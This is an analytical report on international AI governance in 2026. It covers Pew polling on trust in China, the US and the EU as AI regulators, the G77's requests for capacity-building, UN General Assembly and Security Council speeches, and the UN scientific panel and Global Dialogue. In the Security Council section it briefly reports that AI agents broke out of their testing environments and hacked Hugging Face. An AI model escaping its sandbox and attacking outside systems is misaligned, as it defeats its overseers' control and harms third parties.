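Countries' images changed a lot in the year after Pew's survey, which allows a rough check on whether trust follows a country's general image. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. In most of the countries, more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States. The United States was ahead in only six, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. Opinion moved quickly in Canada, where 57% of people had a favourable view of the United States and 14% of China in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 33% and 44%. Across the 36 countries, only 23% of people had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, according to *New poll shows eroding global trust in Trump and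 America* (Razdan, 2026).

If trust in a country to regulate AI follows its image, the United States should have lost ground to China. Pew returned to the subject in a 37-country study of attitudes to AI, which Lippert presented in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (September 2026). In the seven middle-income countries where Pew asked about regulation, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). Moira Fagan, one of the Pew researchers, linked China's rating to its improving image in many middle-income countries over the past year.

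Pew surveyed mostly different countries in 2025, so the apparent reversal since then may not reflect a change in opinion. The middle-income medians that year were 50% for the United States, 42% for the EU and 39% for China. The News International lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem as places where people trusted China most, and none of them was in the 2025 survey. Some were already friendly to China in general. In Pakistan, for instance, 84% of people call China a reliable partner and 36% say so of the United States, so Pakistanis might have given the same answers about AI a year earlier. The new figures show that China leads in parts of Asia and the Middle East, but not that Indians or Kenyans have changed their minds.

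*China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reported the finding as a general lead for China, based on 12 countries and regions. With so few places, the result depends heavily on which ones Pew chose. The EU's lead in 2025 was also partly due to the number of EU members surveyed.

Other questions in Pew's 2026 surveys bear more directly on motive, although they are about foreign policy, not AI. Among South Africans, 64% said that China takes account of the interests of countries like theirs, and 42% said so of the United States. That 22-point gap is much wider than the 7-point gap Pew found when it asked South Africans about regulating AI in 2025. America's image worsened between the two surveys, which may explain some of the difference. Some South Africans may also think American regulators are capable but not expect them to consider South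 Africa. Across 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45% for China. However, Schulman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two powers on taking account of other countries' interests in four of the six Latin American countries they surveyed.

Public First, a consultancy in London, polled 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most of them thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China trailed on trust (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*; Chen, 2026, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). The poll covered AI broadly rather than regulators, but it supports treating ability and trust separately.

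Surveys also give conflicting results on whether China's image is improving. Pew found that it was, but *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) reports on a survey that found falling trust in both countries' leadership. People can like a country more while losing faith in it as a world leader, and the two surveys may also have covered different places. Either way, China does not automatically gain the trust that the United States loses.

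Attitudes to AI could also affect trust in its regulators. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, but worry was high in Western countries. If excitement about AI makes people trust its regulators more, all three powers may find it harder to earn public trust in rich countries than elsewhere.

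Pew finished its interviews in June 2026, so respondents had little or no time to react to that month's US executive order on frontier models, and they were interviewed before the July meetings in Geneva and Shanghai. Public opinion of the three powers as AI regulators since those events is still largely unknown.

### The countries missing from the surveys

Neither Pew's surveys nor the nine-country study included a low-income country. In Africa, Pew surveyed only Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in 2025, and added Ghana in 2026. These are four of the 54 states in the UN's African group, and none is French-speaking or in North Africa. Pew did not survey Central Asia, the Caribbean, the Pacific islands or the Gulf monarchies in either year. The Gulf monarchies include Saudi Arabia, a possible host for large data centres.

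Many of the missing countries, especially those in Africa, have also had little part in making the rules. Their governments are among the most likely to have to rely on a foreign regulator's judgement, but there is almost no evidence on whether their citizens would accept it.

Poor countries that Pew did not survey may not resemble the poorest ones it did. Kenyans, Nigerians and Indians had high trust in the United States. But Bangladesh and Pakistan, also fairly poor, preferred China in 2026, and Indians gave China less than half the rating that Kenyans did. A country's relations with each power seem to matter at least as much as its income, so survey results from Kenya are a poor guide to opinion in Senegal or Uzbekistan.

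## What developing-country governments ask for

Pollsters have asked few people in the poorest countries about foreign AI regulators, but the governments of those countries have stated what they want, often through the G77 bloc. Uruguay delivered the bloc's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The group considers AI "first and foremost, a development issue". Its members want to use AI in schools, hospitals, farming and public administration, and they judge international governance largely by whether it helps them do so.

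The G77 argued that these benefits depend on infrastructure, skills, finance, technology and "policy space", meaning a state's freedom to choose its own laws and economic strategy. A government uses policy space when, for example, it favours local AI companies in public contracts or regulates chatbots differently from the EU. The group also called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI, and wanted member states to stay at the centre of the process there.

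### The four requests

The group's first request was to make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, beyond occasional training courses. It wants support for universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations, along with technology transfer and fair access to data and digital infrastructure.

Its second request was for money, through "innovative voluntary financing options" that the UN Secretary-General had set out in a report. Third, it asked for the Global Dialogue to help governments find partners and expertise, as well as give them a place to exchange views. Finally, the group asked the UN's scientific panel, the Dialogue and the UN agencies to work together so that scientific evidence leads to practical help.

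None of these requests would restrict AI developers, and because the financing is voluntary, none would oblige rich countries to pay. The G77 addressed safety in a single paragraph near the end. It endorsed "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI, human oversight, transparency and safeguards against bias, and said all countries would need concrete support to put these principles into practice.

Six months earlier, the G77 had said even less about safety. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) of 13 January, for the first consultations on the Dialogue, contains neither "safe" nor "secure". The nearest equivalents are "reliable" and "explainable". The group was already asking for finance, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries", a phrase it dropped in July. It also wanted the Dialogue to have a "strong intergovernmental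 foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to the results.

The G77's additional language on safety may reflect the July agenda more than a change of view. Safe AI was one of that agenda's four themes, while the January meeting dealt with how to organise the Dialogue. The G77 also used the scientific panel's report selectively. It cited the panel's findings that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, models and expertise. It did not mention the panel's finding, noted by Tanner and colleagues, that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind.

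The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, went further in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It called for mandatory technology transfer and for governments to treat national data used to train AI as a sovereign resource. It also asked for "interoperability, not uniformity", meaning that national rules should work together without being identical, and for developing countries to have a substantive part in setting safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. A bloc as large as the G77 may find it harder than a research organisation to agree on requests this specific.

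### Capacity-building before safety

The UN held six months of consultations before the Geneva meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This could suggest that governments worry less about safety than companies, academics and civil society do.

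The wording of the question, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its own submission, weakens that reading. Respondents could choose up to four themes from a list that included both safe AI and capacity-building, so they could choose both. The question also asked for "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". A government might consider an uncontrollable AI system the worst danger and still choose capacity-building, because it can train its own officials but cannot change how a company in California trains a model.

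The ranking also covers both rich and poor governments, so it can't show how developing countries alone would have ranked the themes, although they make up most of the UN's membership.

The split is also not simply between rich and poor countries. The Global South Alliance (2026), a civil society coalition, called for agreed "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that are unacceptable because of their risks to human rights, democracy and society. This is much closer to a request for prohibitions than anything the G77 asked for. Neither the coalition nor governments can speak for everyone in the Global South.

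Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, makes a good argument that capacity-building is part of safety in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (November 2026). He said many countries lack the means to test models built elsewhere or to prepare for incidents such as cyberattacks. According to World Bank figures he cited, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. If an AI agent broke into hospital systems in a country without such a team, the break-in might go undetected, so a rule requiring the government to report it would be of little use.

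Language is another reason. In a November brief, the UN's scientific panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). A company that tests its chatbot mainly in English could miss dangerous medical advice in Hausa, which testers in Nigeria would be more likely to find. Their results could help both the company and Nigerians.

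Much of what governments call capacity-building does little for safety. A new data centre can help a country's companies without helping its regulator test AI systems. The G77 included regulators among the institutions that need support, but did not ask for model testing or incident response. It proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain "access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". The South Centre did ask for the ability to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems", so its statement supports the safety argument for capacity-building much better.

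Local capacity also can't deal with every risk. A well-staffed team in Accra could find faults in a medical chatbot and limit the damage from a cyberattack, but it could not stop a foreign laboratory from building a model that escapes human control, and the G77 proposed nothing that would prevent this. The consultation is poor evidence that governments are indifferent to safety, but the G77's statements do show that safety was not the group's main reason for wanting capacity.

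The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, took up part of the G77's case. Their summary, published by the UN's digital technology office (ODET) in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists the need to build "capacity, not access alone" as an area of emerging agreement. The distinction matters because a country can subscribe to a powerful model without having any means of checking it.

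### What governments said in September 2026

The G77's members disagree sharply despite their joint position, and their differences became clearer when leaders spoke for their own countries at the UN General Assembly. Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five statements four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September, in the same week, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

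Recent accidents had made those risks less hypothetical. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei briefed the Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), their proposals included shared reporting of AI incidents, common standards for measuring what models can do, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

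The United States opposed any larger role for international institutions. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A day earlier, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). Developing countries asking for binding global rules therefore wanted something that one of the two major AI powers had just refused.

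#### Pakistan and Nigeria

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the Council the most detailed developing-country response to calls for slower AI development. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he asked for guardrails, regulations and governance frameworks, and said that humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of future AI capabilities. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning that leading countries and companies must not use safety to keep control of the technology. A safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion if a few set the pace while restrictions held back everyone else.

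Pakistan had raised both concerns before. A year earlier, its defence minister had told the Security Council that AI must not become a tool of "coercion, or technological monopoly", and called for a ban on applications without meaningful human control (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025)). In November 2026 Pakistan insisted that decisions about nuclear weapons stay strictly under human control (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026)). Its demand for restraint is therefore clearest in military matters, where it faces a neighbouring nuclear-armed rival.

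Nigeria sounded much more relaxed. Vice President Kashim Shettima, speaking on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." In *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, a collection of extracts from the speeches, Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) describe this as pushing back against a risk-first approach.

Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026) supports that description only in part. Shettima compared AI to a knife, which an attacker can use to kill and a surgeon can use to save a life. He traced much of the anxiety about AI to "the distrust we have allowed to grow among us". He was rejecting fear of the technology, but he took no position on binding rules, and his comparison is compatible with them because surgeons need licences.

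#### A share in writing the rules

Barbados and the Democratic Republic of the Congo focused more on who makes the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report). She also objected to these countries receiving standards they had too little part in creating.

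South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for the same on behalf of Africa. Both he and the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI to the continent's critical minerals, which include Congolese cobalt. They presented African countries both as suppliers the AI industry needs and as countries it had left out.

Mottley was more specific in November, at an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown. An interviewer asked whether an AI laboratory should pay for the damage if its agents broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to shut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica, she said yes to both and wanted the power to cut off a model to be "a condition of the sale". A small state could put such a condition in a contract without waiting for a treaty, if the seller wanted its business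 enough to agree.

#### Convention, national choice or no advance regulation

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye, which is not in the G77, asked for a UN convention on AI and said that a common legal framework was long overdue. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that failing to regulate AI and large technology companies would be an "unforgivable historical omission". He accused a handful of those companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel.

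India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and decisions about how to use them. As a potential supplier, India also offered to include AI in its partnerships with other developing countries, whereas Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

President Javier Milei of Argentina was the most hostile to regulation. In his view, government control over innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create. He promised not to regulate in advance, and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies operating with AI agents. Limiting liability is nearly the opposite of Mottley's position, since she would want a developer to pay if its AI agent damaged a foreign bank.

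### Safety rules and access

The table sorts ten governments by whether they supported binding rules on AI and whether they asked for more access to technology, skills or money. It is based on the September speeches and, for Barbados, the Bridgetown summit.

| Government | Binding rules | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Against regulating in advance | Seeks companies and investment |
| Bangladesh | No clear position | Strong demand |
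| Barbados | For, including liability and a power to cut off models | Main demand is a share in writing the rules |
| Brazil | For regulating AI and large technology companies | Not a main theme |
| DR Congo | No clear position, but wants a share in writing the rules | Strong demand, including a capacity-building fund |
| India | No clear position; defends national choice | Offers partnerships to other countries |
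| Nigeria | No position | Invites partners to work with its young people |
| Pakistan | For, including limits on speed | Strong demand |
| South Africa | No clear position, but wants an African role in making rules | Wants more technological development in Africa |
| Türkiye | For a UN convention | Not a main theme |

Of these ten governments, four supported binding rules in some form, one opposed regulating in advance, and five took no clear position. They are not a representative sample. Jahangir and Hendrix quote only a sentence or two from several of them, including Türkiye, India and Argentina, so other passages in the speeches could change their place in the table.

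The demands for safety and access conflict less than the phrase "safety versus development" suggests. Jahangir and Hendrix describe Pakistan as taking a middle position on slowing AI, but Dar asked for a good deal of both safety and access. He might accept a rule that slowed the leading companies while helping other countries use existing models, but probably not one that limited chip exports to Pakistan, however much it reduced risk.

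The positions described as "for binding rules" also differ in their aims. Erdoğan's convention could be mainly about safety, or just as easily about weapons, data or access to technology. Lula was mainly concerned with the power of large companies. Neither position amounts to support for the controls on frontier models that Bengio and others want.

India can insist on building its own models and still agree to some safety rules, such as a rule against using AI to make biological weapons. It would find it harder to accept a licensing system that let foreign officials decide which countries may train a powerful model.

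The demand for a share in writing the rules doesn't fit either column well. Barbados, the DR Congo and South Africa all made this demand, and Dar said that decisions about managing the risks of AI "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". A major AI power could give a country chips, training and money without giving it any influence over the rules, which would leave at least Mottley's main complaint unaddressed.

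### The missing reference to human rights

The G77 did not mention human rights in its January or July statement. Three legal scholars pointed out the July omission in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The words "dignity" and "freedom" are missing too. The EU and Australia, by contrast, called in Geneva for AI grounded in international human rights law. The scholars conclude that governments disagree about whether AI needs a global approach based on human rights.

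Uruguay delivered the G77's statement, which didn't mention human rights, and then mentioned them in its own. A joint statement has to be acceptable to governments as different as Uruguay, China and Saudi Arabia, so it may leave out principles that many members support. Leaving human rights out of a national statement doesn't prove opposition to them either, since Japan also left them out of its own. The G77 did endorse respect for international law and safeguards against discrimination, which overlap with human rights.

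The co-chairs' summary of the whole meeting does include the protection of human rights and children among its recurring themes, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. But Uruguay might support a safety rule based on human rights even if the G77 as a bloc did not. For example, some G77 members would find it harder to accept a ban on using AI to identify protesters than a ban on using it to design a virus.

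The legal scholars thought that commitments were most likely on universal access to AI and the capacity to govern it. They also noticed that participants had offered little about a forum that could keep AI development from endangering peace and security. If they are right, the UN process could make progress on what most developing countries want first while leaving others to deal with the largest risks.

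### How capability gaps divide the Global South

Some of these differences follow from what countries can do. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, compare developing countries' infrastructure, research, investment, skills and regulatory institutions. All of Africa has about 260 data centres by the count they use, less than 6% of the number in the United States. They argue that such gaps limit the policies a government can realistically choose, whatever its ideology. They combine capability with each country's policy priorities to produce four types:

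- **Development-first:** countries that direct AI mainly towards development goals, such as most members of the African Union.
- **Rule-balancing:** countries that adapt outside rules on safety and compliance, such as the members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.
- **Sovereignty-shaping:** countries that seek technological and regulatory independence, such as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.
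- **External-embedding:** countries that depend on regional and international frameworks, such as the Pacific island and Caribbean states.

The types help explain what governments ask for. India can defend a right to build its own models because it has the engineers and the market to do so. That right would be of little use to Fiji, which may benefit more from a ready-made UNESCO framework it can adapt. Bangladesh's request for affordable access also makes sense for a buyer, as does India's offer of partnership for a potential seller.

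They explain views on safety rules less well. India and Brazil belong to the same type, but Lula's remarks on AI centred on regulation and Jaishankar's on national choice. Barbados belongs to the type with the least capability, yet it hosted a safety summit and asked for stronger controls over AI companies than most larger states did. Perhaps a country that can't build or test frontier models has more reason to want them controlled, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Otherwise more of the poorest countries should have asked for binding rules in September, and the DR Congo and Bangladesh gave priority to other things.

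Cai and Guan base their types on strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of cooperation, which usually change more slowly than speeches, so a few speeches can't refute the types. But domestic politics also matters. Argentina's opposition to regulation reflects Milei's general hostility to state intervention at least as much as the country's supply of engineers or data centres, and another president could reverse that opposition.

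Cai and Guan expect developing countries to cooperate loosely on particular issues, such as cheaper computing power, open models and data in local languages. They think the Global South is unlikely to become a "third pole" in AI governance alongside the major powers soon. The G77's statements fit this forecast, since the group agreed readily on capacity and finance and said little about the rules its members disagree on.

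The report also argues that inclusion depends more on providing capability than on "seats at the table". That emphasis suits China, which offers developing countries technology and cooperation, and the report's authors work at a Chinese institution. Mottley and Wagner would probably disagree. A country with good computers and well-trained officials may still have to follow rules that others wrote.

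### What speeches reveal about trust

In the September passages, the speakers discussed trust in general terms, focusing more on motives and control than on competence. None of them gave an opinion on the AI work of the EU's AI Office or any other named regulator.

Dar's warning comes closest to the argument that perceived motives affect whether states accept safety rules. He was willing to consider slower development, but not if its purpose or effect was to exclude other countries. However, a restriction on chip sales would hurt Pakistan whether the officials who imposed it feared accidents or foreign competition, so we can't tell from his speech alone whether Pakistan objects to the motive, the harm or both. Dar didn't say which governments he had in mind, but he may have been thinking mainly of the US, since he praised China's new AI organisation, of which Pakistan is a founding member.

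Mottley's answer about the kill switch shows that she is unwilling to depend on a company's good behaviour. A buyer who can cut off a model at any time has less need to trust its developer. But a government might want that power even over a supplier it trusted, because a reliable developer's model can still fail.

In Nigeria's address, Shettima said that institutions earn trust "when their decisions improve lives". This suggests that results matter more than fair procedures, so a regulator would gain more trust in Abuja by preventing a bank fraud than by holding another consultation. But Shettima was speaking about governments and international institutions in general, and Nigerian officials may apply a different test to a foreign agency that wants access to their data.

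The G77 prefers the UN on grounds of legitimacy, which is little evidence of whether the group thinks UN officials could assess a frontier model. The preference also serves the members' interests, because each state has one vote in the General Assembly and developing countries hold most of the votes. Because the group negotiates alongside China, its joint statements are unlikely to contain criticism of Beijing. The lack of complaints about Chinese regulators in those statements is therefore no evidence that members trust them.

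Governments also tailor their statements to their audience. A minister who wants foreign funding has good reason to stress how unfairly AI is distributed. A president risks very little by asking for a UN convention while the United States refuses to consider one, and the request may please voters at home. Joining an organisation is usually a stronger signal than giving a speech, since it can annoy a rival power or bring obligations later. But joining does not necessarily mean that a government trusts the officials who regulate AI in Washington or Beijing. Argentina may have joined the American-led Pax Silica for investment, and Pakistan may have joined China's organisation because of a long alliance.

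## Influence through the United Nations

Saint Kitts and Nevis has around 50,000 people and almost no AI industry, but in the UN General Assembly it has one vote, just as the United States does, and neither has a veto. The G77's 134 members would make up a two-thirds majority if they all voted together. They can use that majority to set up institutions and decide what those institutions work on, but not to make law for AI companies.

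### Votes, blocs and posts

Countries that negotiate as a bloc can share the work as well as combine their votes. A small country may have only a handful of diplomats in New York, too few to follow every negotiation on digital technology, so one person can speak for the whole group. The Council on Foreign Relations profile *Tony Oweke* describes an adviser at Kenya's UN mission who represented the G77 on AI. But the group can ask only for what all its members will accept.

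The resolution that creates a UN body gives it a mandate, which usually sets out what the body may study or discuss, who appoints its members and when its work ends. If a government gets a phrase about computing power into the mandate, it can cite that phrase whenever officials set the body's agenda.

Small states can also hold the posts that shape a text. The President of the General Assembly often appoints two ambassadors to lead a negotiation, typically one from a rich country and one from a developing country. These "co-facilitators" draft the text and revise it as delegations object, so they choose which compromises the other delegations debate. Spain and Costa Rica co-facilitated the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. El Salvador and Estonia then co-chaired the first Dialogue. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*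 describes their appointment as an effort to move away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. The change was modest, since Estonia belongs to the EU and El Salvador had joined the American-led Pax Silica less than two weeks before the Dialogue met. Co-chairs also need every delegation's cooperation, so they have more influence over wording than over what a major power will accept.

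### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The scientific panel began as a proposal from the expert group that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023, the same group that counted 118 states outside all seven AI initiatives. In September 2024, UN members agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology. They settled the terms 11 months later in resolution 79/325.

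| Date | Step | How states decided |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Consensus |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 sets the terms for the panel and the Dialogue | Consensus |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, in Geneva | No negotiated text; the co-chairs published a summary in September |
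| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, in New York | Governments are to agree on priorities in separate consultations |
| September 2027 | Review of the Compact | Scope still open |

The Dialogue gave developing countries a forum that every state could join and an agenda that included their main concerns. According to the United Nations, its topics include gaps in countries' capacity, access to AI applications, high-performance computing in developing countries, and open-source software, data and models. The resolution requires geographic and gender balance, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). Chatham House regretted that the first two meetings would be in Geneva and New York, because travel costs and visas could keep some participants from the Global South away.

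In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recalls that the G77 wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating its experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel, and the G77 did not get the guiding role it wanted for governments.

The G77's request had precedents. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure. Governments also help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. The AI panel has no such plenary. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution and left the panel's two co-chairs and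 up to three vice-chairs to write its rules.

The lack of a plenary may not have been bad for countries with little AI expertise. A plenary would have given Fiji a say over the panel's summaries, but it would have given the United States, China and Saudi Arabia one too. Oweke notes that approving the IPCC's reports has become harder as climate change has become more political, and its assessments take six or seven years. A government that can't test models itself probably gains more from a prompt, frank report than from a chance to edit a slow one. But it has to trust the experts more, because it has no formal way to correct them.

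### The vote on the panel

The United States let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025. It was willing to be isolated, since at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Six months later, when the Assembly met to appoint the panel's members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted the call for a vote.

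The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

The vote shows that the United States could not stop other countries from creating an institution it opposed. It is weaker evidence of the G77's unity. Paraguay and Tunisia are members of the group, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote. Some may have been absent or had no strong view. A state can also lose its vote by falling two years behind on its UN dues, and at the same meeting the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get back below that limit.

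### The panel's members and first report

The Secretary-General selected the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. States had to accept or reject the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against only one expert.

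Critics have questioned how global the panel is. Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* says that more than two thirds of the members come from the Global North or are dual nationals of a country there. Including dual nationals makes the figure hard to interpret, because it would count Ressa, who also has American citizenship, as a Northern member despite her decades of work in the Philippines. Still, the criticism is partly fair. A researcher who left Lagos for California years ago would add to the panel's geographic balance but might not know what a Nigerian regulator needs.

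In its preliminary report, released in July 2026, the panel documented how few countries and companies lead AI development. It also concluded, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how the technology develops, and not just from unequal access. This finding is very useful to the G77, whose diplomats can now cite 40 experts as well as the bloc's own statements when they seek support for universities or regulators.

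The report did not recommend any policies. The co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work as a source of evidence. Leaving them out was probably wise when the United States already accused the UN of trying to regulate AI, but it made the report less useful to small governments. The French government has plenty of officials who can turn a finding about weak control methods into a draft law, but a ministry with two people working on AI may not be able to do this. One of the panel's planned shorter briefs, on how well different governance instruments work, could help such ministries without telling them which instrument to choose.

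Avoiding recommendations also does little to settle whether the panel is independent of the AI industry. Tanner and colleagues cite an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three other researchers, published two days after the panel presented its report in Geneva. The article's title states that the report "does not establish its independence". This is a narrower criticism than saying companies or governments control the panel, because an independent panel could still fail to demonstrate its independence.

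Oweke had given reasons for concern before the report came out. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Industry also funds much of the AI research that the panel is meant to synthesise, so even a panel without any company employees would depend heavily on work that companies paid for or chose to publish.

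Four members out of 40 cannot outvote the rest, and the panel would know less about frontier models if it excluded everyone who builds them. It is more important that outsiders can see how the panel handles conflicts of interest. When the members were appointed, the United Kingdom urged them to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Visible safeguards matter especially to a government that trusts neither American nor Chinese officials to judge a frontier model, because the panel is one of its few other sources. Without them, that government would have to trust the panel without being able to check its fairness.

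### The Geneva session

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the official count in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states sat at the same table, but not all of those invited attended. Estimates of total participants range from more than 3,000 (CADE) to more than 4,200 (EJIL: Talk!).

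The United States attended despite its objections, but at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke for it and emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Other countries sent more than 60 ministers. The EU's speaker was also an official, Roberto Viola, who runs the European Commission's department for digital policy, so sending a speaker below ministerial rank was not in itself a snub.

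Some participants found the meeting less open than its guest list suggested. Five civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, complained in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. They thought women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, and asked the organisers to help people from the Global South get visas in future.

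The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. According to UN ODET, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI can do a great deal for development, provided that governments weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
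- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, and children in particular need protection.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These are the co-chairs' observations. Governments did not negotiate the summary line by line, and no state has to act on it. The second area is close to what the G77 asked for, and the fourth supports the group's preference for the UN. The third goes further than the G77's statement, which left out human rights.

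None of the four areas deals with testing or controlling the most capable models, and the meeting produced no agreed response on that subject. In a United Nations transcript, a co-chair of one of the sessions recalled Secretary-General António Guterres stressing common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. The panel's report had also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

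### Agreement among 193 states

Universal membership is both the UN's main advantage in AI governance and its main difficulty. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that it gives the process its legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder. If delegations decide by consensus, a text has to be acceptable to the United States, China, Russia, the EU and the G77. They can all support helping poor countries use AI, but they are much less likely to agree on who may inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

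Developing countries could use their majority instead, and a vote in November 2026 gave some idea of how that might work. Russia introduced a draft resolution on AI governance in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI and included a clause on protecting human rights.

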